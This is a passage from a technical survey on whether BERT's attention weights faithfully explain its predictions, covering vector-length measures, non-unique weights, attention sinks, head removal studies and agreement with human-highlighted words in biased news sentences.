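Recurrent classifiers have the same problem, and Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to reduce it in training. One of their methods adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden vector $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at that position,

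$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength. Others attach the word's vector to the hidden vector, or also train the network to predict masked words, as BERT's developers did. Tutek and Šnajder conclude that such training makes attention more credible as a faithful explanation. However, they define a faithful map as one that puts most of its weight on words that a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

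### Large weights on small vectors

In the first layer, each position still holds only its own word, but the weight is just one of two factors in what the word contributes. A head multiplies its weighted sum by its part of the matrix $W^O$. Since this operation is linear, one can apply it to each vector before summing:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O ,$$

where $b^V$ is a learned constant. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed to measure the contribution of position $j$ by the length of the vector that it adds, $\alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. A weight of .8 on a vector of length .1 adds a vector of length .08. A weight of .2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length .4. The attention map would show the first position as four times as important as the second, although it contributes only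 a fifth as much.

Differences this large are unusual in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ran pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that in an average head the standard deviation of $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ was 22% of its mean. Lengths between .78 and 1.22 times the mean are therefore typical, although in one second-layer head they ranged from about 1 to 12.7. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was .75, compared with only .06 for its attention weight.

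To see what typical differences can do, take the weights from the map of "the plot was painfully dull" in the first section. Suppose that the two common words have vectors of length .78 and the two words the person highlighted have vectors of length 1.22:

| Word | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | .30 | .78 | .23 |
| plot | .10 | 1.00 | .10 |
| was | .25 | .78 | .20 |
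| painfully | .15 | 1.22 | .18 |
| dull | .20 | 1.22 | .24 |

"Dull" rises from third place to first. Measured against the person's highlights, token F1 for the top two words rises from 0 to .50, and AUROC from .33 to .67. With lengths in this range, however, two words can switch order only if the larger weight is less than about 1.6 times the smaller, so the correction would not reverse the order of two words weighted .8 and .2.

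The extreme cases are mostly special tokens and punctuation, on which BERT often places large weights. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −.69, so the two largely cancelled each other out. For ordinary words, the correlation was −.06.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) includes a short proof of how such a combination can arise in a one-layer model where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and its output is its own transformed vector. If the correct output there is zero and the model's error is at most $\eta$, that vector has length at most $\eta$. Later positions can then put a large weight on the first token and add almost nothing to their vectors. The proof does not cover BERT, where positions can also attend to later ones, but the same combination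 appears in the measurements for [SEP].

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German–English translation model, using human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English one. Choosing the source word with the largest contribution instead of the largest weight reduced the alignment error from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer, and from 68.5% to 60.4% on average over layers. This shows better agreement with human annotators in a different kind of model from BERT, but it does not test faithfulness.

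A vector's length can also mislead because it ignores direction. If two positions add the vectors (.4, 0) and (−.4, 0) and a third adds (0, .08), the first two cancel and the sum is (0, .08). The third position supplies the entire result, even though its vector is by far the shortest. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. And because the measure applies to positions, the mixing problem also affects it in every layer after the first.

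### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head attends to three words whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (.5, 0, .5), which highlight the first and third words, give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0, 1, 0), which highlight only the second. A softmax cannot produce an exact 0, but it can get arbitrarily close.

Brunner and colleagues worked out when this has to happen in a transformer. Let $a$ be the row of weights for one query and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$, leaving out the constant. Adding a change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the output as it was, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

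$$\tilde a\, T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0 .$$

Each row of $T$ has 768 numbers in BERT-base, but it is computed from a value vector of only 64, so the first condition gives at most 64 independent equations. The second condition adds one more. Each token adds one unknown, so with 66 or more tokens the unknowns outnumber the equations and a nonzero solution must exist. Softmax weights are all above 0, so adding a small enough multiple of $\tilde a$ won't make any of them negative. In the example there are three unknowns and two equations, and a solution is $\tilde a = (1, -2, 1)$. If the weights start out equal, adding a sixth of $\tilde a$ gives (.5, 0, .5), and subtracting a third of it gives (0, 1, 0).

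This argument applies to longer texts, such as the average IMDb review, but not to most of the maps that researchers compare with human highlights. The sentences and posts in those experiments often have only 20 to 30 tokens, well below the limit.

Below the limit, the vectors must still be sufficiently independent for the weights to be unique. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives the condition for a simplified attention layer without feed-forward networks or layer normalization. The output determines the weights if the value matrix has full rank and the tokens are affinely independent, meaning that no token is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. The values 1, 2 and 3 are not affinely independent, since 2 is the average of 1 and 3.

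Trained BERT seems to meet the condition on short inputs. When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the weights stayed the same for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens. The value vectors can still be nearly dependent. If the vectors at two positions are almost equal, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the output, even though the exact weights are unique. *The Geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) discusses a known tendency of repeated attention to align the value vectors, which the feed-forward networks counteract. Its case study used RNA sequences, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is for sentences.

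The weights are also unique only for a given head output, not for a given prediction. A head's output has 64 numbers, while a two-class prediction is a single probability, so many different head outputs can lead to the same prediction. Even in a seven-token sentence, other weights could therefore leave the predicted probability unchanged. If the classifier doesn't use a head's output, unique weights are no more informative than non-unique ones.

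### Effective attention and the replies

Brunner and colleagues suggested that researchers of long texts look at effective attention, which is what remains of the weights after subtracting the part that $T$ maps to zero:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}(a) .$$

Here $\text{LN}(T)$, the left null space, is the set of all row vectors $v$ with $vT = 0$. For the values 1, 2 and 3, both (.5, 0, .5) and (0, 1, 0) become about (.14, .29, .43), which again gives an output of 2. Effective attention depends only on the values and the output, so it removes the ambiguity but also loses the distinction between the two maps. Its entries need not sum to 1, and some can be negative, which makes them hard to display as highlighting.

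*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) compared the two kinds of map in BERT-base fine-tuned on five tasks. On RTE, a sentence-pair task like SNLI, the estimated share of maps with a vertical stripe, where most positions attend to the same token, fell from 27.9% to 11.5%. On the single sentences of SST-2, it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. On most tasks, [CLS] in the last layer attended much less to [SEP] and punctuation, and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns.

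Their results for short inputs should be read with caution. They state the condition for a difference in terms of the maximum input length, which they set to 128, rather than the length of each sentence. For a sentence of 25 tokens with independent value vectors, there is nothing to subtract, so any difference may come from the padding that fills the input to 128 positions.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that Brunner and colleagues had left out how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. With 64 numbers in each query and key, the matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64, so a head cannot produce every set of weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review of 66 to 128 tokens that they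 tested. All of these sets gave the same output, but required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.

This weakens the original argument for long texts too. It does not prove that the weights are unique, because some alternatives might satisfy the rank limit even though a random one is unlikely to. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to non-uniqueness. They propose transformers with smaller keys, which restrict the possible weights further, or with larger values, which raise the length limit. These changes did not reduce accuracy in their one-layer models. On IMDb, accuracy was 88.4% with keys of a single number and 80.3% with the usual 64. They trained these models from scratch, so the result may not hold for BERT.

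Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, accept that uniqueness matters. In their view, a faithful explanation has to support the claim "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different", which is false when different weights give the same prediction. They change the projection so that the resulting weights, which they call efficient attention, also sum to 1. These weights can be negative, although the paper claims to prove that they can't. For example, for the values 0, 1 and 10 and the weights .98, .01 and .01, the projection gives about .55, .49 and −.04. Their experiments used Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, not transformers.

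Naim and Asher's demand for uniqueness is also open to question. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace applies here too, since a head used the weights it computed even if others would have worked equally well. Naim and Asher themselves accept that a review may contain several passages, each sufficient for a favorable label. The non-uniqueness argument does rule out treating the exact size of each weight in a long text as a measure of how much the output depended on that position.

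Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, examines whether a model's outputs on all possible inputs determine how it computes its weights. They generally do for stacks of single-head attention without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Two such models that always give the same output also have the same score matrices, when these are expressed in terms of the original inputs. This is consistent with the example of 1, 2 and 3, because different weights can give the same output on one input but different outputs on others.

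The same work shows that the output can contain very little evidence of later layers' scores. Konda considers tokens that differ from their common mean by a small amount $\varepsilon$. A layer's scores shift the mean in proportion to the square of the differences entering the layer, and the differences leaving it are proportional to the cube of those entering. The first layer's scores therefore affect the average output at order $\varepsilon^2$, the second layer's at $\varepsilon^6$ and the third layer's at $\varepsilon^{18}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are about $10^{-2}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-18}$. If one layer makes all the token vectors equal, later scores have no effect. BERT's residual connections carry the differences between tokens forward, so the problem need not be this severe.

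### Routes around the head

An attention map can describe a head perfectly and still explain little of the prediction. In the last layer, the incoming [CLS] vector already contains information from the previous eleven layers, and the residual connection adds it to the outputs of all twelve heads. Suppose, ignoring layer normalization and the last feed-forward network, that the score for "negative" is the sum of 3.0 from the incoming [CLS] vector, 0.2 from the displayed head and 0.3 from the other eleven heads. The total score of 3.5 gives a probability of about 0.971. Without the displayed head, the score is 3.3 and the probability is about 0.964.

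*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) included the residual connection and layer normalization in its measurements of BERT-like models. It found that the exchange between tokens through attention affects the vectors less than researchers had assumed. This weakens the case against attention maps in one respect, because positions that keep more of their old vectors mix less, but it also means that the weights account for less of what happens in a layer. A small average effect can still be essential to a task, as DistilBERT's need for learned weights on MNLI suggests.

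The feed-forward networks process each position separately, but they can also change how much each word contributes to a vector. If the vector at "film" contains components from "film" and "dull", the network can amplify one and suppress the other without using any attention weights. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the vector-length analysis to these networks and reports that they do alter the mix of context in each vector.

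Heads in the same layer can also cancel each other out. Two heads can both put a weight of .9 on "dull" but add opposite vectors. The word then contributes nothing, although averaging the two attention maps still gives it a weight of .9. The appendix to *Attention is Not Only a Weight* handles this by adding the vectors from all heads and measuring the length of the sum.

Heads can also divide the same computation in different ways. Suppose a layer has to compute $x_1 + 2x_2$. One head can attend only to the first position and multiply by 1, while the other attends only to the second and multiplies by 2. Or one head can use the weights (.5, .5) and multiply by 1, while the other uses (.25, .75) and multiplies by 2. The sum is the same for every input, but the attention weights differ. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity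 in a synthetic task, where heads with overlapping, spread-out weights can replace heads that each attend to one position. One head's weights may therefore reflect how training happened to divide the computation, even when the layer as a whole always computes the same thing.

### Agreement within a layer

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, compared attention weights with gradients in pretrained BERT-base. They used 1,800 examples from MNLI, each with at most 64 tokens so that the attention weights would be unique. They computed the gradients with Hidden Token Attribution, first measuring how strongly each head's output responds to each vector that enters the layer, and then how strongly it responds to each input token.

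Within the layer, attention and gradients agreed closely, with an average correlation above .85 for 90% of the heads. This follows almost directly from the formula for the head's output. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient of $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ with respect to $v_j$ is $\alpha_j$, so only the effect of each vector on the weights themselves disturbs the match. Pascual and colleagues therefore used the result to check their gradient method rather than to defend attention as an explanation of predictions.

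Kobayashi and colleagues point out that both measures ignore the size of the vectors. In a product $kx$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $k$ whether $x$ is .1 or 2. A head that puts a weight of .8 on a tiny vector would therefore look the same by either measure as one that puts that weight on a large vector, so agreement between the measures does not resolve the objection.

The agreement weakened when Pascual and colleagues traced the heads' outputs back to the input tokens. After four layers, most heads had a correlation below .5, and in the last four layers the median was below .25. Since the weights matched the gradients within each layer, Pascual and colleagues attribute the drop to mixing in earlier layers. For example, heads in late layers attend mostly to positions after the current one, but the traced contributions come about equally from both sides because those later positions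 already contain a good deal of information from earlier words.

A first-layer map avoids this problem because the vectors that enter the first layer are the input tokens themselves, but eleven more layers separate the map from the classifier. The experiment also used a model without fine-tuning. Its attribution stops at the output of each head, so it shows which words reach a head but not whether a prediction depends on that head.

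## What single BERT heads attend to, and what removing them changes

In 2019 several groups studied the individual heads of trained transformers. Some recorded which tokens each head attends to, and others removed heads and measured how much worse the model performed. None of these experiments measured plausibility, because they didn't compare attention weights with the words people highlight as reasons.

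### Attention to [SEP]

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads attended mainly by position, with four putting more than half of their attention on the previous token and five on the next. The most common target was [SEP], which received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. It occurs twice in each passage, so equal weights would have given it about 1/64. Heads in early layers favored [CLS], and heads in the last layers favored periods and commas.

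Clark and colleagues thought attention to [SEP] was more likely to be a "no-op" (an instruction that does nothing) than a way for heads to read information that [SEP] had collected about a whole segment. If [SEP] collected such information, its own attention should spread over the segment, but more than 90% of it went to [SEP] tokens. Since a head's weights must sum to 1, a token that adds little is a harmless place for surplus weight. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

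To check this, they computed how strongly BERT's loss on predicting masked words responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] were very small. If $z_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ and $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \cdot v_j .$$

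A value vector close to zero makes the gradient for its attention weight small on any task, so the gradient check overlaps with Kobayashi and colleagues' later finding that [SEP] tends to combine large weights with short vectors. The gradient also measures the effect of changing one weight alone. In a softmax, weight taken from [SEP] goes to other tokens, which could change the output a lot. The check supports the view that [SEP] itself contributes little, but it doesn't show that moving its weight to other tokens would have little effect.

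### Heads that track grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues also used each head as a simple parser. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the predicted grammatical partner, and compared these predictions with annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their baseline picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the distance that works best for each grammatical relation.

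| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive to its noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

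Some BERT heads identify particular grammatical relations far more accurately than a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, although BERT was not trained to parse. For pairs such as "stock market", the best head is hardly better than always picking the next word, and no single head is good at grammar in general. A small classifier that combined the attention weights of all heads with word vectors found 77% of the relations. It found only 30% with attention weights from an untrained BERT, so BERT's attention contains a good deal of grammatical information, spread over many heads.

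Head 4 of layer 5 is fairly good at coreference, which means linking expressions that refer to the same thing. When something was mentioned again, the head put its highest weight on a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and hand-written rules were right 69% of the time.

These attention patterns don't explain a classifier's label. The head for direct objects links an object to its verb whatever the verb means. If a sentiment classifier were given "she loathed the film", "film" would attend strongly to "loathed" in this head, and a reader could mistake that for the reason behind a negative label. The head would probably also highlight the verb in "she adored the film" or "she rented the film". Whether the classifier uses the link depends on what the verb's vector contains and on whether later layers carry that information to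 [CLS]. The head's own [CLS] row would probably reveal little, since [CLS] is not a direct object and tokens that aren't direct objects mostly attend to [SEP] in this head.

Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, but they don't claim to explain predictions. They consider a grammatical head an important finding even if a model fine-tuned for another task does not always use it.

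### Patterns after fine-tuning

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, examined BERT-base after fine-tuning on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes SST-2, MNLI and RTE. They sorted its attention maps, each showing all the query rows of one head, into five types:

- Vertical: most positions attend to the same token, usually [CLS] or [SEP].
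- Diagonal: each position attends to the previous or next token.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of these two patterns.
- Block: in inputs with two sentences, positions attend within their own sentence.
- Heterogeneous: the pattern varies with the input and fits none of the other types.

They labeled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of them vertical, and trained an image classifier on these labels (F1 of .86) to estimate each type's share of the maps for each task. The heterogeneous type, which they considered the most likely to capture linguistic features, ranged from 32% of maps on MRPC, a paraphrase task, to 61% on QQP, which has pairs of Quora questions. These figures are upper bounds on the share of maps that capture such features, because a map that fits no other type may not capture any.

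On every task except QQP, fine-tuning changed the weights most in the last two layers. It raised accuracy on SST-2 from 49.1%, about chance, to 92%, but the vertical stripes in the attention maps remained. On all tasks, early layers attended to [CLS] and later ones to [SEP]. On some tasks, certain heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words after fine-tuning, but these attention weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. Much of a fine-tuned classifier's attention map therefore comes from pretraining and would look similar for a different task.

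The last-layer [CLS] row, which people display most often, also put the most weight on [SEP] in four of the seven tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. In the other three, its largest weights were on punctuation.

Leaving out the special tokens hides this. Suppose a [CLS] row has weights of .70 on [SEP], .10 on [CLS], and .06, .02, .05, .03 and .04 on the words of "the plot was painfully dull". Dividing the five word weights by their sum of .20 gives .30, .10, .25, .15 and .20, which is the map from the first section. A reader would see "the" in a strong color and couldn't tell that it received only 6% of the head's attention.

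### Why heads attend to uninformative tokens

Researchers now call a token an attention sink if it receives large weights from many positions regardless of its meaning. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, tested the no-op explanation on BERT. In a model fine-tuned on MNLI, they found heads that put nearly all their weight on [SEP], periods and commas. These tokens had small value vectors, so the heads added almost nothing to the vectors passing through the layer.

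To keep the weights on all other tokens close to 0, a softmax needs very large differences between scores. Bondarenko and colleagues suspected that this caused the extreme values found elsewhere in BERT, which make the model hard to compress. They pretrained BERT again with a clipped softmax,

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\text{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -.03$, a weight $p$ becomes $1.03p - .03$, and any weight below about .029 becomes exactly 0. On a 128-token input, equal weights of about .008 would all become 0, so the head would output zero without a sink.

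In the retrained models, the largest values in the attention layers' output fell from about 735 to 20. Perplexity, which measures error in predicting masked words (lower is better), went from 4.49 to 4.41. BERT had apparently needed the extreme values so that heads could do nothing (a no-op), but not to predict words. This is the best evidence for the no-op account in BERT because it comes from changing the model, not just from looking at its attention maps. Heads in the retrained models still showed partial no-ops, so the change removed the extreme values but not the behavior that caused them.

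Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, propose instead that sinks are fixed reference points that help a model keep its token vectors in consistent positions relative to each other. In BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative, they found that the sink moves from the first token in early layers to the last token in later ones. By their measure, the concentration of BERT's attention on sinks rises from 32% in the first layer to 77% in the last. These figures also fit the no-op account, since a reference point and a place for unused weight would both attract attention from tokens throughout the input. *JTCSE* (2025) also reports that BERT-like models favor [SEP] and final punctuation in deeper layers, and treats this as a problem for systems that use the [CLS] vector to represent a sentence.

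In a third account, the sink marks tokens for later layers. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer model in which all tokens after [SEP] attend only to [SEP]. This adds a marker to their vectors, and the second layer uses the marker to average just those tokens. The marker has to be large enough for the second layer to detect, but BERT's vectors at [SEP] tend to be small. The no-op account therefore fits BERT better, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also describes BERT's special tokens as places for surplus attention.

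The constructed model lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Decoders, the models behind chatbots, have the same restriction, and most recent work on sinks studies them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks in decoders limit how much the tokens' vectors mix. In models trained with a special start token at the beginning of every text, removing that token from the input also removed the sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in the decoder Mistral-7B. It counted weight on sinks separately, as each head's rate of abstention, and left it out of all other figures. These explanations may not apply to BERT, where every position can attend to the whole text and the main sinks in later layers come at the end of a segment. But reporting the abstention rate next to a map would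 be just as useful for BERT, because it would show how much attention the rescaled weights leave out.

### Removing heads from a trained model

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by giving every token the same weight, $1/L$ for an input of $L$ tokens. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced the head's output with zeros. These two interventions can have very different effects. For example, a head might put a weight of .94 on [SEP], whose vector has length .1, and .01 on each of six other tokens, whose vectors have length 1. Its output has a length of at most .154, so zeroing it changes little. Equal weights would instead make the head add the average of all seven vectors to every position, and that average could have a length of up to .87.

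For every task, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling certain single heads improved the score. The largest gain from a single head ranged from .1 points on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points. These gains are less striking than they look because each is the best of 144 heads or 12 layers, and the RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so 3.2 points is about nine of them. On MNLI and QNLI, which are much larger, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to .2 points.

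Two heads in pretrained BERT linked words to their roles in a described situation. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" attends to "he". Over 473 annotated sentences, the highest weights on such links averaged .20 and .21 in these heads, above the 99th percentile for all heads. But disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. Displaying one of these heads would therefore show a real linguistic pattern that has no detectable effect on the label.

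The models for STS-B and RTE both depended on head 12 of layer 2 and head 1 of layer 4. On a sample of inputs, these heads put high weights on words that occur in both sentences. The instructions for e-SNLI, a similar task, discouraged annotators from highlighting repeated words, so an attention map from these heads would probably match the annotators' highlights poorly, even though the removal results suggest that the heads matter.

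Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and from an English–French translation model. The translation model has 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only eight of them significantly changed the BLEU score, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones, when removed, and four of those removals raised the score. Most of BERT's heads also made little difference when removed. Heads with a large effect on one part of MNLI tended to have a large effect on another part that contains different kinds of text, so the differences between heads are not just noise.

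They then reduced one layer at a time to its best single head. In BERT, this changed accuracy by between −0.96 and +0.10 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The translation model was less robust and lost 13.56 BLEU points when they did this to its last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence.

If the BERT results added up, the model could lose 11 heads in every layer, or 132 in total. To test joint removal, Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by

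$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| ,$$

where $\xi_h$ multiplies the head's output and is 1 normally and 0 when the head is gone. $I_h$ estimates how much the loss on an average text responds to the head. They removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. On MNLI, accuracy held until about 40% of the heads, or 58, were gone, and then dropped sharply. The limit was about 50% on two other tasks, 60% on SST-2, and only 20% for the translation model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, put the share of removable BERT heads at 70% to 90% and cite Michel and colleagues for it, but the original results are well below that.

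The gap between 132 and 58 shows that some heads are dispensable only because others remain. The ranking is a shortcut, so removing heads in a better order might raise the 58 somewhat.

Accuracy over a test set also reveals little about a head's effect on any one prediction. If removing a head corrects 30 of 1,000 predictions and spoils 30 others, accuracy stays the same even though 60 predicted labels change. Similarly, $I_h$ uses an absolute value so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. A head that makes no difference on average may still determine the prediction for the text whose attention map is displayed. Testing this requires removing the head on that text and checking how the predicted probability changes.

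Even if removing a head changed a prediction greatly, that would show only that the prediction depends on the head's output, not that the head's attention weights correctly indicate which words the output came from.

### The heads that survive pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, wanted to know what the indispensable heads do. They worked with translation models from English into Russian, German and French, whose encoders have six layers of eight heads. In each layer, a few heads contributed much more to the predicted words than the rest. Most of these had one of three roles:

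- Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighboring position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads find a grammatical relation clearly more often than a fixed distance would.
- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

The rare-word head was the most important head in its layer in every model. In a model trained on film subtitles, it put its largest weight on the rarest word in 66% of sentences, excluding sentences that had only very common words. Rare words often carry the content, so an attention map from such a head could easily look plausible. In "the plot was painfully dull", the head would probably favor "painfully" over "was", but it would do so whatever the label was.

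To prune the models, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big).$$

During training the gates are random, and $P(g_h = 0)$ is the probability that a gate is closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Nearly all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, so the final model lacks some heads.

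With only 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, English–Russian translation lost .15 BLEU points. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within .25 points of the full model. Heads with positional and syntactic roles were removed last, and a model with 17 heads still performed every role the researchers had identified. This is stronger evidence for grammatical heads than Clark and colleagues' accuracies because it connects attention patterns to performance. However, the evidence comes from translation, where the grammar of the source sentence often determines the form of the output. A sentiment classifier may need much less grammatical information, as the two dispensable BERT heads suggest.

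*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why so many heads are removable. In its simplified model, a head that has not specialized in a relevant token must still attend to something, so its weights fall on irrelevant tokens. The number of heads that can be removed without much loss is roughly the total minus the number of hidden features in the data. With 12 heads and four features, about eight would be surplus. The surplus heads would still produce attention maps, and a reader could not tell from a single map whether it came from one of them.

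### Compensation between heads

A model may use a head even if removing that head has little effect. Suppose two heads in the same layer both carry evidence from "dull" to [CLS], and either one is enough for the rest of the network to respond fully. The probability of "negative" is .95 with one or both heads and .50 with neither, so removing either head alone has an effect of 0. The model still used "dull", and an attention map of either head that highlighted the word would have been correct.

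Other heads may also change what they do when one is removed. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads, which become active only after another head is removed. In that case, the first head performed the function alone in the normal run, but removing it still changes nothing. The best-known examples come from GPT-2, a decoder, so it is unclear how common such heads are in BERT.

Removing a head can only affect heads in later layers, because all the heads in one layer compute their outputs from the same input. Removing a head from BERT's last layer therefore cannot activate a backup head. A null result there is somewhat more informative than one in layer 5, although the last layer's eleven other heads and the residual connection may still supply the same information.

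Further training lets the remaining heads compensate more for those removed. As Voita and colleagues removed more heads, some of the lost roles moved to the remaining heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The researchers had frozen the decoder, which produces the translation, so that roles could not move there. Because the remaining heads changed, the result shows that 10 encoder heads can do the work, but not that the original model left the other 38 unused. Retraining may also partly explain why they could remove 79% of the encoder heads, while Michel and colleagues, who did not retrain, had to stop at 20% of all heads in their translation model.

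Removing heads in groups can reveal redundancy, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all. Michel and colleagues therefore used shortcuts to choose which heads to remove, as did Voita and colleagues.

Removing a head can also make it look more important than it is. If a head is always active, later layers may never have received an output of exactly zero from it, so the model may fail because that input is unusual, as in deletion tests. Kadem and Zheng discuss a partial remedy called mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Head patching, which researchers have used on news-bias classifiers, instead inserts the head's output on another text.

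Recent causal tests have moved to larger models and to groups of heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) summarizes work by Nam and colleagues, who trained gates to separate heads that help with a task from heads that interfere with it. A head's effect depended on the context and on the other heads, so a head may not have a single importance score.

Kadem and Zheng also report a more selective result by Basile and colleagues, who identified heads associated with particular topics. Removing the heads for countries hurt answers to geography questions but not to other questions. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language cut toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. Selective effects like these are better evidence of a head's function than a general drop in accuracy, because damage from unusual inputs should affect all kinds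 of questions. However, both lines of work used large generative models. A BERT classifier has 144 heads and predicts a single label, so its heads may not specialize in the same way.

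## How well unsupervised BERT attention matches the words people highlight

Developers who fine-tune BERT as a classifier usually give it only texts and labels. This training does not reward attention to the words a person would highlight, so researchers call the resulting attention unsupervised. It may still match the highlights, for example because the words that convince people also help the model predict the label. Several groups have measured this match, and their results range from about chance on biased news sentences to good agreement on misspelled words.

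### Biased words in news sentences

Chen and colleagues used BABE, a collection of 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets. Five trained annotators judged whether each sentence was biased and highlighted the words that made it so. Chen and colleagues kept a balanced set of 2,762 sentences and fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 70% of them. On the test sentences, they compared the last layer's [CLS] row with the highlights by AUROC, where .5 is chance. They also tried a gradient-weighted version of the row,

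$$s_i = \alpha_{\text{CLS},i} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{\text{CLS},i}} ,$$

where $y$ is the model's score for the predicted class. A token gets a high score only if it has a large weight and a small increase in that weight would raise $y$. The table gives the average AUROC, with the standard deviation between sentences in brackets:

| Model | F1 on the bias label | Last-layer [CLS] row | Gradient-weighted row |
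|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .829 | .523 (.218) | .583 (.297) |
| BERT-large | .812 | .554 (.220) | .621 (.321) |
| RoBERTa-base | .843 | .492 (.283) | .687 (.271) |
| RoBERTa-large | .849 | .470 (.284) | .620 (.271) |

All four models classify well, but their [CLS] rows are hardly better than random maps. The test set has about 207 biased sentences, so the [CLS] averages have a standard error of about .015 for BERT and .02 for RoBERTa. BERT-large is probably above chance, and the other three are hard to distinguish from chance. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, scored between .43 and .52.

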